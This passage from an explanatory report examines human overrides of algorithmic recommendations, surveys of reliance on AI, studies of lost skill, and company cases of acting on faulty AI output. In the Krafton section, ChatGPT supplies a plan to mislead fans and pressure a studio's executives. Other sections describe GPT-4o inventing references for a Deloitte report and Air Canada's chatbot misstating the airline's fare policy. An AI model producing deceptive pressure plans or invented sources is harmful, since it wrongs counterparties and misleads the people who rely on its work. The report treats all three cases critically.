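Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied a test that 15 firms used to hire for low-skilled service jobs. The test recommended applicants, but managers could hire someone else. The firms introduced it at different times in different places, so the researchers could compare hires made with and without it. Workers hired with the test stayed about 15% longer.

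The researchers then compared managers who often hired against the test's recommendations with those who seldom did. Given similar applicants, the managers who made more exceptions had worse hires, who left sooner. If these managers had made exceptions because they knew something useful about an applicant, their hires should have been better.

Hoffman and colleagues examined firms that recorded output per hour and concluded that the result was unlikely to come from managers sensibly accepting shorter stays in exchange for faster workers. They think managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken, even if their judgement is sometimes better than the test's.

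Managers were not randomly assigned to make many or few exceptions, so this evidence is weaker than the car-parts trial. Managers who ignore the test may also train new staff badly or give them unpleasant shifts, which would make any hire leave sooner. And although frequent exceptions went with worse hires, some of those exceptions may still have been good decisions.

### Lenders with a slider

Discretion did better in a trial with 428 suppliers that lend to business customers by letting them pay later. For *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) worked with Credit2B, which recommends how much credit each customer should get. Its model, a neural network that learns patterns from examples, predicts whether a customer will pay on time. The average supplier had over 7,000 customers, and many suppliers limited how far their staff could depart from the recommendations.

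In late November 2018, Credit2B gave a random half of the suppliers a slider that raised or lowered the recommended credit limit for each customer. It told them to use the slider to add their "expertise and private information". These suppliers then departed from the recommendations more than before, while the others did not. The suppliers with the slider lent about the same amount in total, but they made many small cuts and fewer, larger increases, and gave more of their credit to customers with lower scores.

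*Technology is changing lending* (Sutherland, 2021) describes larger falls in late payment and bigger sales orders after suppliers departed from the model. Costello and colleagues found that the improvement in credit risk came entirely from private companies with no public accounts and no social-media pages. The slider made no detectable difference to credit risk for public companies or for private ones on social media.

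This suggests that suppliers helped when they knew something about a customer that the model could not get from other sources. They were also more likely to have written comments about the customers whose credit they changed most. In one comment, a customer promised to pay eventually because the supplier had been "cool enough to give us 45 day terms", which would have been hard to predict from a balance sheet.

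When suppliers were competing for a customer, those with the slider took on worse credit risks but won more orders. This need not be a mistake. If goods that cost a supplier $17,000 sell for $20,000, the supplier breaks even at a 15% chance of never being paid. A model trained only to predict late payment does not account for the $3,000 profit. But a salesperson who earns commission on orders might push for a credit limit that loses the firm money, and Costello and colleagues could not observe what each lender stood to gain.

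The trial compared more discretion with less, so it did not test people against AI. The average loan already differed from the recommended limit by 62% before the trial began. The results cover only three months with the slider, and part of the measured improvement was in Credit2B's own later scores, which are weaker evidence than actual payments. Costello also sat on Credit2B's advisory board.

### When an override pays

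Private information helps explain why the suppliers gained and why the buyers did well with new products. The hiring managers presumably had private information too, since they could meet the applicants, but an interview often gives a manager only an impression, not a fact as decisive as Meehl's broken leg. A supplier who has dealt with a customer for years has seen whether that customer pays, and a parts maker knows what dealerships are ordering. Those facts bear directly on the outcome the firm wants to predict.

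People also need to recognize when they have such a fact. The car-parts buyers rejected more than half of the tool's recommendations, including many for established products with years of sales data. As the arithmetic of review suggests, they would have done better to override the tool only on parts they had asked about.

*Rise of the Machines* reports a randomised experiment in American-style car finance, where an underwriter decides whether to lend and on what terms. Algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2% higher loan profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriting. People and the algorithm did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but on riskier and more complex loans, people's results got much worse while the algorithm's stayed fairly stable. This is evidence against letting AI handle routine cases and giving the difficult ones to people.

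Small private firms are also difficult cases, yet suppliers with the slider did better on them. This is probably because the suppliers had dealt with those customers, while a car-loan underwriter may have little information beyond the application, which the algorithm also uses. A complicated file gives a person more facts to combine, which people do badly, but not necessarily any information the algorithm lacks.

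Incentives matter too. In the car-loan experiment, the algorithm's advantage was larger around lending thresholds where underwriters' interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's. For example, an underwriter who gains from approving more loans has a reason to decide that a borderline applicant qualifies. Private information can make this worse because it is hard for others to check.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a Chinese company that lends to small businesses, where loan officers see an AI recommendation and then decide. They found that the officers added more profit over what the AI's recommendations alone would have earned when they used "soft" information, such as a borrower's explanation for a lawsuit or a cash-flow problem, and less when their interests conflicted with the company's. According to *The value of Man in AI and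 Man*, a presentation of the research, people alone made the decisions until 2020, AI alone made them from 2021, and the company brought loan officers back in mid-2023.

That history does not prove that the combination is best, because the economy and the borrowers also changed. The link between soft information and profit is only a correlation. An officer who writes detailed comments may have spent longer on the application, and the extra care could account for some of the profit.

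Firms may be able to encourage better overrides. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu and colleagues in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question AI recommendations rather than accept them automatically. But telling students to verify instructions had no reliable effect in Skitka's flight simulator experiment. Loan officers may have responded better because they know what a doubtful application looks like, though the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

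These lending studies are recent, but they cover systems that score loans, and the Kenyan and Procter & Gamble trials used GPT-4, so none of them shows how often a manager should override a language model from late 2026. A current model can read emails, call notes and loan officers' comments, which gives it some of what used to be private information. There was an early sign of this in the slider trial, where suppliers had nothing to add about private companies that were on social media. People would still have an advantage when they know something nobody has written down, and a firm that stops its buyers from talking to suppliers would lose that information.

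A firm that makes enough similar decisions can test its staff's overrides as the car-parts retailer did, by recording every override and following only a random half. It should start with decisions such as stock levels, where ignoring a good override costs little. A lender would also learn from the test whether any of the applicants its staff would have refused repay their loans.

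## Surveys of reliance on AI and measurements of lost skill

Few firms record when their staff override recommendations, as the car-parts retailer did, so most figures on how often people check AI output come from surveys. The answers depend heavily on the wording of the question, and many of the companies that pay for these surveys sell solutions to the problem the surveys describe.

### What employees admit to

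*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG. More than 32,000 of the respondents were workers, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*.

About 34% of employees in the survey said they had never relied on AI output at work "without evaluating the information", 24% said they rarely had, and 42% said they had sometimes or more often. The widely quoted figure of 66% combines the last two groups, so it includes anyone who skipped the check even once, however minor the task. Desmarais (2025) wrote in Euronews that most employees admit they don't fact-check AI results before using them at work, but the 66% figure doesn't show that they skip the check habitually. On the survey's questions about habits, such as verifying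 output or considering a tool's limitations, about half of employees said they did these things most of the time or always.

People can appear very careful when a survey asks a different question. EliteContentMarketer's *AI Hallucination Rate 2026* (2026) cites a survey of 1,862 business technology buyers by TrustRadius, a software review site. Among those who had used AI in their research, 94% said they checked its answers at least some of the time. A buyer who checks nine answers out of ten and uses the tenth unchecked would count toward both the 94% and the 66%.

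In the Melbourne survey, 56% of employees also said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI, including 25% who said this happened rarely, but the survey had no question about what these mistakes cost. However, 58% of employees said AI had improved the quality or accuracy of work and decisions in their workplace, and 10% said AI had reduced it. AI can cause mistakes and still improve work, just as students with an automated aid in Skitka's flight simulator followed many of its wrong instructions but did better overall.

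Gillespie and colleagues think employees may have understated their misuse of AI, even in an anonymous survey, because people like to look responsible. Employees also can't report mistakes they never noticed, and those who check least probably notice the fewest.

KPMG helped pay for the research. The university team worked independently, and there is no sign that KPMG changed any numbers. However, the firm could benefit from the recommendation that companies invest in AI training and governance, because it sells both.

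In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used generative AI at least once a week. The participants described 936 real tasks and said they had thought critically while doing about 60% of them. People more confident in the AI's ability to do a task reported less critical thinking, while people more confident in their own ability reported more.

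Lee and colleagues did not check whether the AI's answers were right, so their survey does not show that the other 40% reflects overreliance. Someone who asks a chatbot to shorten a meeting invitation may have no need to think critically about the result. People may also be most confident in the AI on tasks it does well, where less scrutiny is sensible. The survey counted only what participants recognised as critical thinking, so someone who corrected a figure out of habit might not have reported it.

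The participants' descriptions of their work are more useful. They said their effort had shifted from gathering information to verifying it, and from solving problems to fitting the AI's answer to their needs. Bainbridge described the same change in control rooms, where operators became supervisors. Microsoft, which sells AI assistants to offices, had no commercial reason to want these results.

### Surveys of mistakes and oversight in 2026

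Surveys of managers differ widely on how often AI mistakes harm companies. *AI Mistakes Already Impacting Business, Say IT Leaders* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,250 IT decision-makers and 1,250 office workers conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. About a quarter of the IT decision-makers said AI mistakes had affected their customers, clients or profits, and 23% said they had affected their company financially. GoTo, which sells communications and IT support software, sponsored the survey.

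Appinventiv, a software developer, cites a 2025 survey of 975 senior executives by the consultancy EY. In the survey, 99% of organisations reported financial losses related to AI, and 64% reported losses above $1 million.

The surveys were only months apart, so differences in their questions and respondents probably explain the gap between nearly universal losses and 23%. EY asked about AI-related risks in general, including breaches of regulations and setbacks to sustainability goals, while GoTo asked about mistakes made by AI. They also questioned different people. An IT manager may never hear that a buyer in another department ordered too much stock on a chatbot's advice, and a chief executive may blame AI for a loss that had several causes. Neither survey's figure shows how often AI recommendations were wrong or how often people accepted the wrong ones.

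Marketing departments can count failures more concretely because their errors appear in public. In a survey of 565 US digital marketers by the marketing agency NP Digital, 36.5% said that incorrect or invented AI content had already been published, according to PPC Land. That figure would include marketers whose only such error was a wrong date in a blog post.

Surveys of human oversight mostly measure whether firms have a procedure, not whether it catches errors. EliteContentMarketer cites a 2026 survey by Fractl, another marketing agency, in which 54% of 150 marketers said their organisation fact-checked its AI content. EliteContentMarketer concludes that nearly half of organisations do not. With 150 respondents, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way, and the survey does not show whether other departments, such as accounts, check AI output.

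Deloitte surveyed far more people for *The State of AI in the Enterprise*, reaching 3,235 business and IT leaders in 24 countries in August and September 2025. Only 21% rated their own company's model for governing AI agents as mature. Deloitte, like KPMG, sells services to help companies improve that governance.

Most employees surveyed by Gillespie and colleagues wanted people to have more control than AI over managerial decisions such as hiring, promotions and pay rises. Asked which division of control was most acceptable, 45% chose 75% human and 25% AI, and 14% wanted no AI at all. Another 29% chose an even split, and 12% wanted AI to have most or all of the control.

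These percentages are hard to turn into a procedure. Suppose AI reduces 200 applications for one job to a shortlist of five, and a manager spends two days interviewing those five. The manager has done most of the work, but the AI has rejected 195 of the 199 unsuccessful applicants.

### The 47% that nobody can trace

Sources disagree about whom the best-known statistic on this subject describes and where it came from. UD (2026), a Hong Kong technology company, reports that 47% of companies admitted making at least one major business decision in the past year based on "hallucinated" AI content, and credits a 2026 report by Suprmind AI. Appinventiv gives the same percentage for enterprise AI users instead of companies, and credits a 2026 dataset from AllAboutAI.

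An earlier version appears in *The Hidden Cost Crisis* (Spivack, 24 May 2025), which reports that 47% of enterprise AI users admitted basing a major decision on "potentially inaccurate" AI content. Spivack attributes this to a 2025 Deloitte survey, *Enterprise AI Decision-Making Risks*, but gives no link, sample size or question wording. No Deloitte survey with that title can be found. Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* survey cannot be the source, because its fieldwork began three months after Spivack's article.

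The claim also became stronger as it spread. Almost anything a chatbot writes is potentially inaccurate, so Spivack's 47% could include a manager who used one for a major decision and got excellent advice. Changing "potentially inaccurate" to "hallucinated" implied that this manager had acted on something false. UD's version then applied the percentage to companies instead of users, so a company with 50 managers would count even if only one of them had made such a decision.

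Similar numbers from unrelated surveys make the claim that AI recommendations lead to wrong business decisions look better supported than it is. TechIntelPro describes a survey by Skyword, a content marketing company, in which 46% of full-time employed Americans said they had made major decisions based primarily on AI recommendations. In the same survey, 47% of respondents had taken significant action based on AI-generated information. The survey was about consumers and brands, so these may have been personal decisions, such as buying a car, rather than business ones. NP Digital found that 47.1% of marketers encounter AI errors several times a week, but that figure doesn't show whether they act on those errors.

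The true figure might be lower or higher than 47%. A company that puts the statistic in a board presentation because several websites repeat it makes the same mistake people use the statistic to warn about, which is accepting a plausible claim without checking the source.

### An accounting firm that lost a skill

Employees' reports about their skills are contradictory. In the GoTo survey, 39% of workers said relying on AI was making them less intelligent, and 30% felt they could not function without it. In the Melbourne survey, 49% said they had at least sometimes used AI to do a task instead of learning how to do it. Yet 55% said AI had increased the use and development of skills in their workplace, and only 13% reported a reduction.

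Measurements of lost skill from AI use are scarce. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) includes 584 empirical papers, of which only 21 concern AI. Most of those 21 relied on self-reports. The review covers only harmful effects, so it cannot show whether AI does people's thinking more harm than good.

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the clearest business cases of deskilling, at an accounting firm that had automated its fixed-asset accounting with ordinary software. Fixed assets are things a business keeps for years, like machines and buildings. An accountant spreads the cost of each one over its useful life and works out the gain or loss when the business sells it. For example, a €50,000 machine with a five-year life might lose €10,000 of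 its value in the accounts each year. If the business sells it after three years for €25,000, it makes a €5,000 gain, because the accounts still value the machine at €20,000.

This is simple for one machine but harder for thousands of assets with different lives, repairs and tax rules. The software did the work well enough that the accountants came to depend on it. They then followed its work less closely, stopped keeping their own knowledge up to date and checked its results less carefully. As they understood less, they had to depend on the software more, which weakened their understanding further.

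Managers did not interrupt this cycle because the work was still getting done, and they had little reason to ask whether anyone could do it without the software. The accountants remained responsible for the results, but neither they nor their managers fully recognised the accountants' loss of skill.

The loss became obvious when the firm stopped using the software and the accountants had to do its work themselves. They no longer understood the work well enough, and had to rebuild knowledge that the firm had assumed it still had.

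Rinta-Kahila and colleagues reconstructed these events largely from interviews. Nobody had tested the accountants before the automation, so there is no measure of how much skill they lost. Anyone who joined after the software arrived may never have had the skill. The study also began with a firm where something had gone wrong, so it does not show how many firms replace similar software without trouble.

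The case is a reason to doubt the 55% who think AI is improving skills in their workplace, because these accountants would probably have given a reassuring answer too before they lost the software.

### Doctors before and after AI

A study of colonoscopy includes a measure of performance from before the AI was introduced, which the accounting case lacks. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one.

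*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined records from four centres in Poland. At the end of 2021, the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. Doctors then used it in some colonoscopies but not in others, depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

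The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as the patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

If the AI caused the whole fall, about 6 in every 100 patients examined without it left with an adenoma that the same doctors would have found a few months earlier. But the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to have AI or not, so anything else that changed at the same time could have caused the fall. For example, the centres recorded 1,382 examinations, with and without AI, in the three months after introducing it, compared with 795 in the three months before. The heavier workload may have left doctors more tired or hurried.

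The detection rate in examinations with AI was also lower than the doctors had achieved before the AI arrived, at about 25% compared with 28.4%. Randomised trials have generally found that this kind of AI increases detection. So either the system was unusually unhelpful in these centres, the later patients had fewer adenomas, or the doctors' work had changed in some other way. Either of the last two could account for part of the fall in detection in examinations without AI.

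Three months is also a short time for an experienced doctor to forget what an adenoma looks like. The doctors may have kept the skill but got used to waiting for the system to mark the screen, and so searched less carefully when it was off. A hospital could test this by having some doctors work without AI for a month. Their detection rate should recover quickly if the problem is inattention, but probably more slowly if they have lost the ability to recognise subtle growths.

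Patients are harmed in either case, but the hospital would need a different remedy for each. A business has the same problem when an underwriter misses a suspicious claim while the fraud software is down. The underwriter may have forgotten the signs of fraud, or may not have realised that the software wasn't checking for them.

### Programmers who never learned

The doctors and some of the accountants had their skills before they had the technology, but a trainee who uses AI from the first day may never learn those skills. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this for Anthropic in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a randomised trial with 52 mostly junior programmers. All used the programming language Python regularly, but none knew Trio, a Python library for writing programs that handle several jobs at once.

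Each programmer did two short coding tasks with Trio. Half of them, chosen at random, could ask an AI assistant that had access to their code and could write the correct solution. The others had only instructions and web pages. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the ideas they had just used.

Programmers with AI scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for those without it. The gap is about three quarters of a standard deviation, which is large for a teaching experiment. It was widest on questions about debugging, or finding out why code does not work. The programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to solve them, which may be how they learned. Those with AI finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

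Programmers who had the assistant write everything, or who kept asking it to fix their errors, mostly scored below 40%. Those who asked it to explain the ideas, or who had it write code and then asked questions about that code, averaged 65% or more, close to the scores of people working without AI. But the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have scored higher because they were more eager to learn. To find out whether asking for explanations protects learning, researchers would have to tell a random half of the programmers to do it.

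One quiz is limited evidence. Participants took it right after the tasks, so the gap might have closed or widened over the following weeks. The sample was also small, at 52 people. Most participants had no job that depended on knowing Trio, whereas an employee who will work with a library for a year has more reason to understand it. The assistant was a chatbot, while many programmers in late 2026 use agents that write and test whole programs. Shen and Tamkin suspect that agents would harm learning more because they leave less for the learner to do.

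A stronger objection is that the quiz tested people on something AI could do for them, so scoring 50% without it may not matter if a programmer will always have AI. But somebody has to decide whether the AI's code is safe to use, and debugging is much of that job. Anthropic sells AI for programming, so the result goes against its commercial interest, as the survey's result went against Microsoft's.

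Something similar can happen to a whole team. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) describes students who built a software product during a one-semester course. By the eighth week, simple changes were breaking unexpected parts of the product, and progress had stalled. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey questioned them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together.

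Storey calls this loss of shared understanding "cognitive debt" and attributes it partly to cognitive surrender. Writing even bad code requires a programmer to form some idea of how it works, which accepting AI code may not. One student team is only an anecdote, and student projects also failed before AI existed. But a business can develop the same problem without anyone's individual skill declining. For example, a pricing team of excellent analysts may have no one who knows why last year's model gives regular customers a discount.

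### When the loss matters to a firm

A person who has lost a skill can usually relearn it faster than a beginner can learn it, and may remember enough to question a strange result. A firm whose staff never learned the skill has to teach them from the beginning, and may no longer employ anyone who can.

A firm can also lose a skill through staff turnover, even if nobody forgets it. This loss is easy to miss while some experienced staff remain. Suppose ten accountants can all do fixed-asset work by hand. Each year two of them retire, and two graduates who have only ever used the software replace them. After three years, four of the original ten remain, which is still enough to answer everyone's questions, but after five years there are none.

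The graduates may also arrive with less practice. Over three quarters of the students in the Melbourne survey, most of whom were at university, said they had used AI to do something instead of learning how to do it, though this includes those who rarely did so. The survey did not measure whether they learned other things with the time they saved.

Firms do not need to preserve every skill. Hardly any accountants can calculate logarithms by hand, and this does not harm their clients. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues accept that firms must let obsolete skills go to benefit from automation, but they think the danger arises when workers remain accountable for a task they no longer understand.

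The harm from losing a skill also depends on how quickly the firm would need it back. An accountant whose software fails can often finish the accounts a week late, or the firm can buy another program. A doctor cannot relearn how to spot an adenoma halfway through an examination. Most business decisions are closer to the accountant's, but a trader whose pricing model fails while the market is falling may have only minutes.

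A firm can roughly compare the cost of manual practice with the loss it prevents. If the ten accountants each spend two hours a month doing fixed-asset work by hand, at €50 an hour, the practice costs €12,000 a year. If there is a 5% chance each year that the software will be unavailable when the accounts are due, and being unable to do the work would then cost €100,000, the practice prevents an expected loss of €5,000 a year. It therefore isn't worth the money if its only benefit is insurance against a breakdown.

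But accountants who can do the work themselves may also notice when the software gets it wrong. If practice lets them catch one extra error a year that would have cost €10,000, the yearly benefit rises to €15,000 and the practice pays for itself. If the software becomes so accurate that they catch such an error only once every five years, the yearly benefit falls to €7,000, and the firm would do better to let the skill lapse and call someone who still has it when needed.

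## Companies that acted on faulty AI output

Surveys measure how often companies report AI mistakes but rarely show how a particular mistake happened. Lawsuits show more, because each side has to hand over its messages and answer questions about them. One of the most detailed accounts of an executive acting on a chatbot's advice comes from a dispute over a video game.

### Krafton's plan to avoid a $250 million payment

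In October 2021 Krafton, the South Korean publisher of *PUBG: Battlegrounds*, bought Unknown Worlds, the studio behind the underwater game *Subnautica*. It paid $500 million upfront and promised up to $250 million more as an earnout, a payment that depends on how well a business does after its sale. Lori Will (2026), the judge in the later lawsuit, writes in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* that Krafton would owe $3.12 for every dollar of the studio's revenue above $69.8 million, measured over its best four consecutive quarters before a deadline at the end of 2025. The sellers could extend the deadline by six months.

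The studio would reach the $250 million cap with revenue of about $150 million. Until then, each extra dollar of revenue cost Krafton more than three dollars, so Krafton had a strong reason to want a successful game released after the deadline. The sellers protected themselves by keeping control of the studio. Its founders, Charlie Cleveland and Max McGuire, and its chief executive, Ted Gill, could decide when games launched as long as one of the three still worked there. Krafton could dismiss them only for serious misconduct, such as fraud or intentional dishonesty.

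In spring 2025 the studio was preparing to release *Subnautica 2* that August in early access, where players buy an unfinished version and help improve it. Krafton's finance team forecast that the launch would trigger an earnout of $191.8 million, or $242.2 million in the best case. Krafton valued the whole studio at about $93.5 million. Changhan Kim, Krafton's chief executive, had led the purchase and feared looking like a "pushover".

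On 2 June Maria Park, Krafton's head of corporate development, warned Kim that firing the three executives would probably not cancel the earnout, even if Krafton had cause, and could lead to a lawsuit. Kim then asked ChatGPT, and the answer was that the earnout would be "difficult to cancel". Kim complained to Park that this was "a contract under which we can only be dragged around". Moments later, Park sent Kim the clause that gave the executives control of the studio.

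At ChatGPT's suggestion, Kim set up a task force called Project X to negotiate a deal on the earnout or take over the studio. Kim also asked ChatGPT what to do if the negotiations failed, and sent its plan to Richard Yoon, Krafton's head of strategy and operations.

The plan advised Krafton to tell fans that the dispute was about the quality of the game, and to take control of the studio's code and its publishing rights on Steam, an online shop for PC games. It also advised Krafton to prepare its legal defence, and to combine legal and financial pressure with incentives for people at the studio who might compromise.

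Krafton followed most of this advice. It locked the studio out of Steam and sent the founders a legal letter. It also falsely stated on the studio's websites that the founders were considering an invitation to lead the game's development again. On 1 July it dismissed all three executives. The only reason it gave was that they intended to release the game too early.

Several people at Krafton had doubts, but none of them outranked Kim. Park told Kim that the game was not in such bad shape, and Krafton's own creative director favoured releasing it that year. Thiago Oliveira, whom Krafton had assigned to support the studio, told a colleague that people seemed to be looking for excuses not to pay. But when negotiations stalled, Yoon, who had the plan, wrote that it "might actually be easier to just do a takeover", and Kim replied, "Set a date."

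On 16 March 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled that Krafton had broken the contract by dismissing the executives without cause and taking control of the studio. By then Krafton had stopped using the early release to justify the dismissals, and argued instead that the founders had hidden how little they were working and that all three executives had secretly downloaded company files. Judge Will found that Krafton had long known about the founders' reduced roles. She also found that the executives were wrong to download the files, but had done so to protect the studio's work during a takeover, not to deceive anyone.

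The court ordered Krafton to reinstate Gill and extended the earnout deadline by 258 days, the time Gill had been out of the job.

### Did Kim defer to ChatGPT?

Kim testified to using ChatGPT to learn what rights Krafton had and to get faster answers, "just like Google search", according to GamesRadar+'s *Krafton CEO confirms he actually searched on ChatGPT for faster answers*. If that was the purpose, Kim had an answer on 2 June, and it matched Park's. Someone who deferred to AI would have stopped there, but Kim asked for a strategy. ChatGPT supplied one as requested, as the law firm Sidley points out in *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies*.

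Kim rejected advice that turned out to be right, then accepted advice that suited what Kim already wanted to do, which does not look much like cognitive surrender. A chatbot may be especially convenient for choosing advice this way. Kim had to either explain to Park why her warning didn't settle the question or ignore her, whereas anyone can ask a chatbot a new question that assumes its last answer doesn't apply.

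Kim deleted his ChatGPT conversations about cancelling the earnout and about failed negotiations, although others from around the same time survive, according to PC Gamer's *After Krafton denied its CEO consulted with ChatGPT on the Subnautica 2*. The court could quote the plan because Kim had sent it to Yoon, but it did not have Kim's questions or any warnings ChatGPT may have given in the rest of the conversation.

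Kim's message to Park, translated from Korean, reads "Now, chatgpt starts to answer" that the earnout is difficult to cancel. The word "starts" may mean that earlier answers were more encouraging. *From Chatbot to Chancery*, by the law firm DarrowEverett, says that ChatGPT suggested the task force "after some coaxing", but the court's opinion mentions no coaxing.

Kim had involved Krafton's legal department by the end of May and was considering dismissals before asking ChatGPT about the earnout. The part of the plan that the judge quotes does not recommend dismissing anyone. *A gaming CEO asked ChatGPT how to avoid paying a $250 million* (Gioino, 2026) therefore exaggerates ChatGPT's part by stating that Kim bypassed the legal team and by blaming ChatGPT, in a photo caption, for telling the company to oust Gill.

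ChatGPT recommended taking control of the studio's publishing rights, which was bad advice because the contract let the executives decide when to launch. Nobody knows whether ChatGPT had been given that clause, but Kim had seen it because Park had sent it. ChatGPT probably made the takeover faster and better organised, but there is little evidence that it gave Kim the idea of getting rid of the executives.

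Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger note in *How a Buyer’s AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy* that the ruling sets no new legal standard for the use of AI. Krafton would have broken the contract in the same way if a consultant had written the plan instead of an AI.

### What the plan cost Krafton

*Subnautica 2* came out in May 2026, nine months late, and sold five million copies in 22 days, according to 문 (2026), in *[종합] 크래프톤, 상반기 역대 최대 실적 …'PUBG·서브노티카2' 쌍끌이*. Krafton's finance team had expected about 1.67 million sales by the end of 2025. Because of the court's extension, the sellers could count revenue until at least September 2026.

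The two sides settled on 1 July. Krafton did not disclose the terms (문, 2026, *크래프톤, '서브노티카' 언노운월즈 전 경영진과 합의*). Gill, who left the studio again as part of the settlement, told Bloomberg that staff would receive "significantly more" than the original contract promised. The money will go to everyone at the studio, including people who joined after the sale (GamesRadar+, *Subnautica 2 devs win*). GamingBolt's *Subnautica 2 Studio CEO Departs Again as Krafton Caves to Paying Promised* puts the total at over $250 million.

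Krafton would have owed most of that money anyway, because a successful game would have triggered a large earnout. The plan cost Krafton whatever it paid beyond the original terms, plus its legal fees and any harm from the delay. Outsiders cannot calculate that total. During the lawsuit, Krafton maintained that the game had not been ready in 2025. The judge doubted this but did not have to decide it. Nine more months of work may have improved the game.

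Krafton made a net loss in the second quarter of 2026, partly because of the earnout, even though its operating profit was a record for a second quarter. Kim was still chief executive at the end of July.

### Zillow's house prices

Kim used a chatbot for one dispute, whereas Zillow, the American property website, relied on forecasts for thousands of purchases. Its Zillow Offers business, which began in 2018, bought houses, made minor repairs and tried to resell them within months. To make an offer, Zillow had to predict what the house would sell for.

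In November 2021 Zillow announced that it would close its home-buying business. It wrote down the value of its houses by about $304 million in the third quarter because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose up to $265 million more in the next quarter and planned to cut about a quarter of its staff.

Rich Barton, then Zillow's chief executive, said "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". House prices had risen unusually fast during the pandemic and then more slowly, and a model that learns from past sales is likely to miss such a change. But forecasting errors alone do not explain the size of the losses.

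A company can lose money in this business even if its model is right on average. Suppose two houses are each worth $400,000, and the model values one at $420,000 and the other at $380,000, so its average valuation is correct. If Zillow offers those amounts, the first owner is likely to accept and the second to refuse, so Zillow ends up with the house it overvalued. Owners also know about leaks and noisy neighbours that the model may have missed. Zillow therefore needed to offer well below its forecasts, which would have meant buying fewer houses.

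In the third quarter, Zillow bought more than three times as many houses as it sold, and in October it stopped making new offers because it could not renovate the houses fast enough. Shareholders who sued the company alleged that it had raised its offers above its model's prices to grow faster. If they are right, the people who could have corrected the model's errors instead added to the losses those errors caused.

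The view that Zillow's strategy failed more than its model seems largely right. Overpaying by 5% for 100 houses at $400,000 each costs $2 million, which a company of Zillow's size could have accepted as the cost of learning, but the same error on 10,000 houses costs $200 million. Zillow could have waited to see what its first few hundred houses sold for in a slowing market before buying thousands more.

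A better model might not have saved Zillow Offers, since its rival Opendoor stayed in the business and had large losses when the housing market weakened in 2022. Zillow's write-down was also a forecast, and the company later reported selling its remaining houses faster and on better terms than it had projected.

### Deloitte's invented references

Unlike a bad price forecast, which becomes clear when the house sells, an invented reference can go unnoticed until somebody tries to find the book. In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte wrote a report for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations on the system that automates penalties for jobseekers who fail to meet their obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000.

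After the department published the report, Christopher Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found that it cited academic works that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. One reference credited a law professor at the same university with a book that Rudge had never heard of and that seemed outside the professor's field.

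Knowledge like Rudge's helps people catch plausible errors, but Deloitte could have found this one without an expert in welfare law, simply by searching for the titles. At five minutes each, checking 140 references would take less than 12 hours and cost a tiny part of the price of such a contract. The department's staff could have done the same before they accepted the report.

In October the department published a corrected version, with a disclosure that Deloitte had used GPT-4o, a large language model, for some of the work. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee but did not publicly confirm that the model had invented the references, though such models are known to invent works with plausible titles.

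The department maintained that the report's findings and recommendations had not changed. Rudge argued that readers could not trust recommendations with such a foundation. The department may be right if the findings came from Deloitte's own examination of the system. But if Deloitte could remove a reference without changing the argument it supported, the reference had probably added only an appearance of authority. A client would struggle to tell which other parts of the report also serve only that purpose.

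### Air Canada's answer to a grieving customer

Air Canada's chatbot answered a customer without anyone checking the answer first, whereas Deloitte's staff had a chance to check the text before the client saw it. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied afterwards.

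Air Canada refused Moffatt's claim because its policy did not allow claims after the journey. The chatbot had included a link to a page that explained this. An employee later admitted that the chatbot's words had been misleading, and the airline offered Moffatt a C$200 voucher. Moffatt, who had kept a screenshot, took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In February 2024, the tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

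Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The airline tried to shift blame from itself to the system, which is the reverse of a moral crumple zone, where the nearest human takes the blame for a system's failure.

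Rivers also rejected the argument that Moffatt should have followed the link. A customer has no reason to know that one part of a company's website is more accurate than another. Air Canada knew its own policy and could have tested the chatbot with a question bereaved customers were bound to ask.

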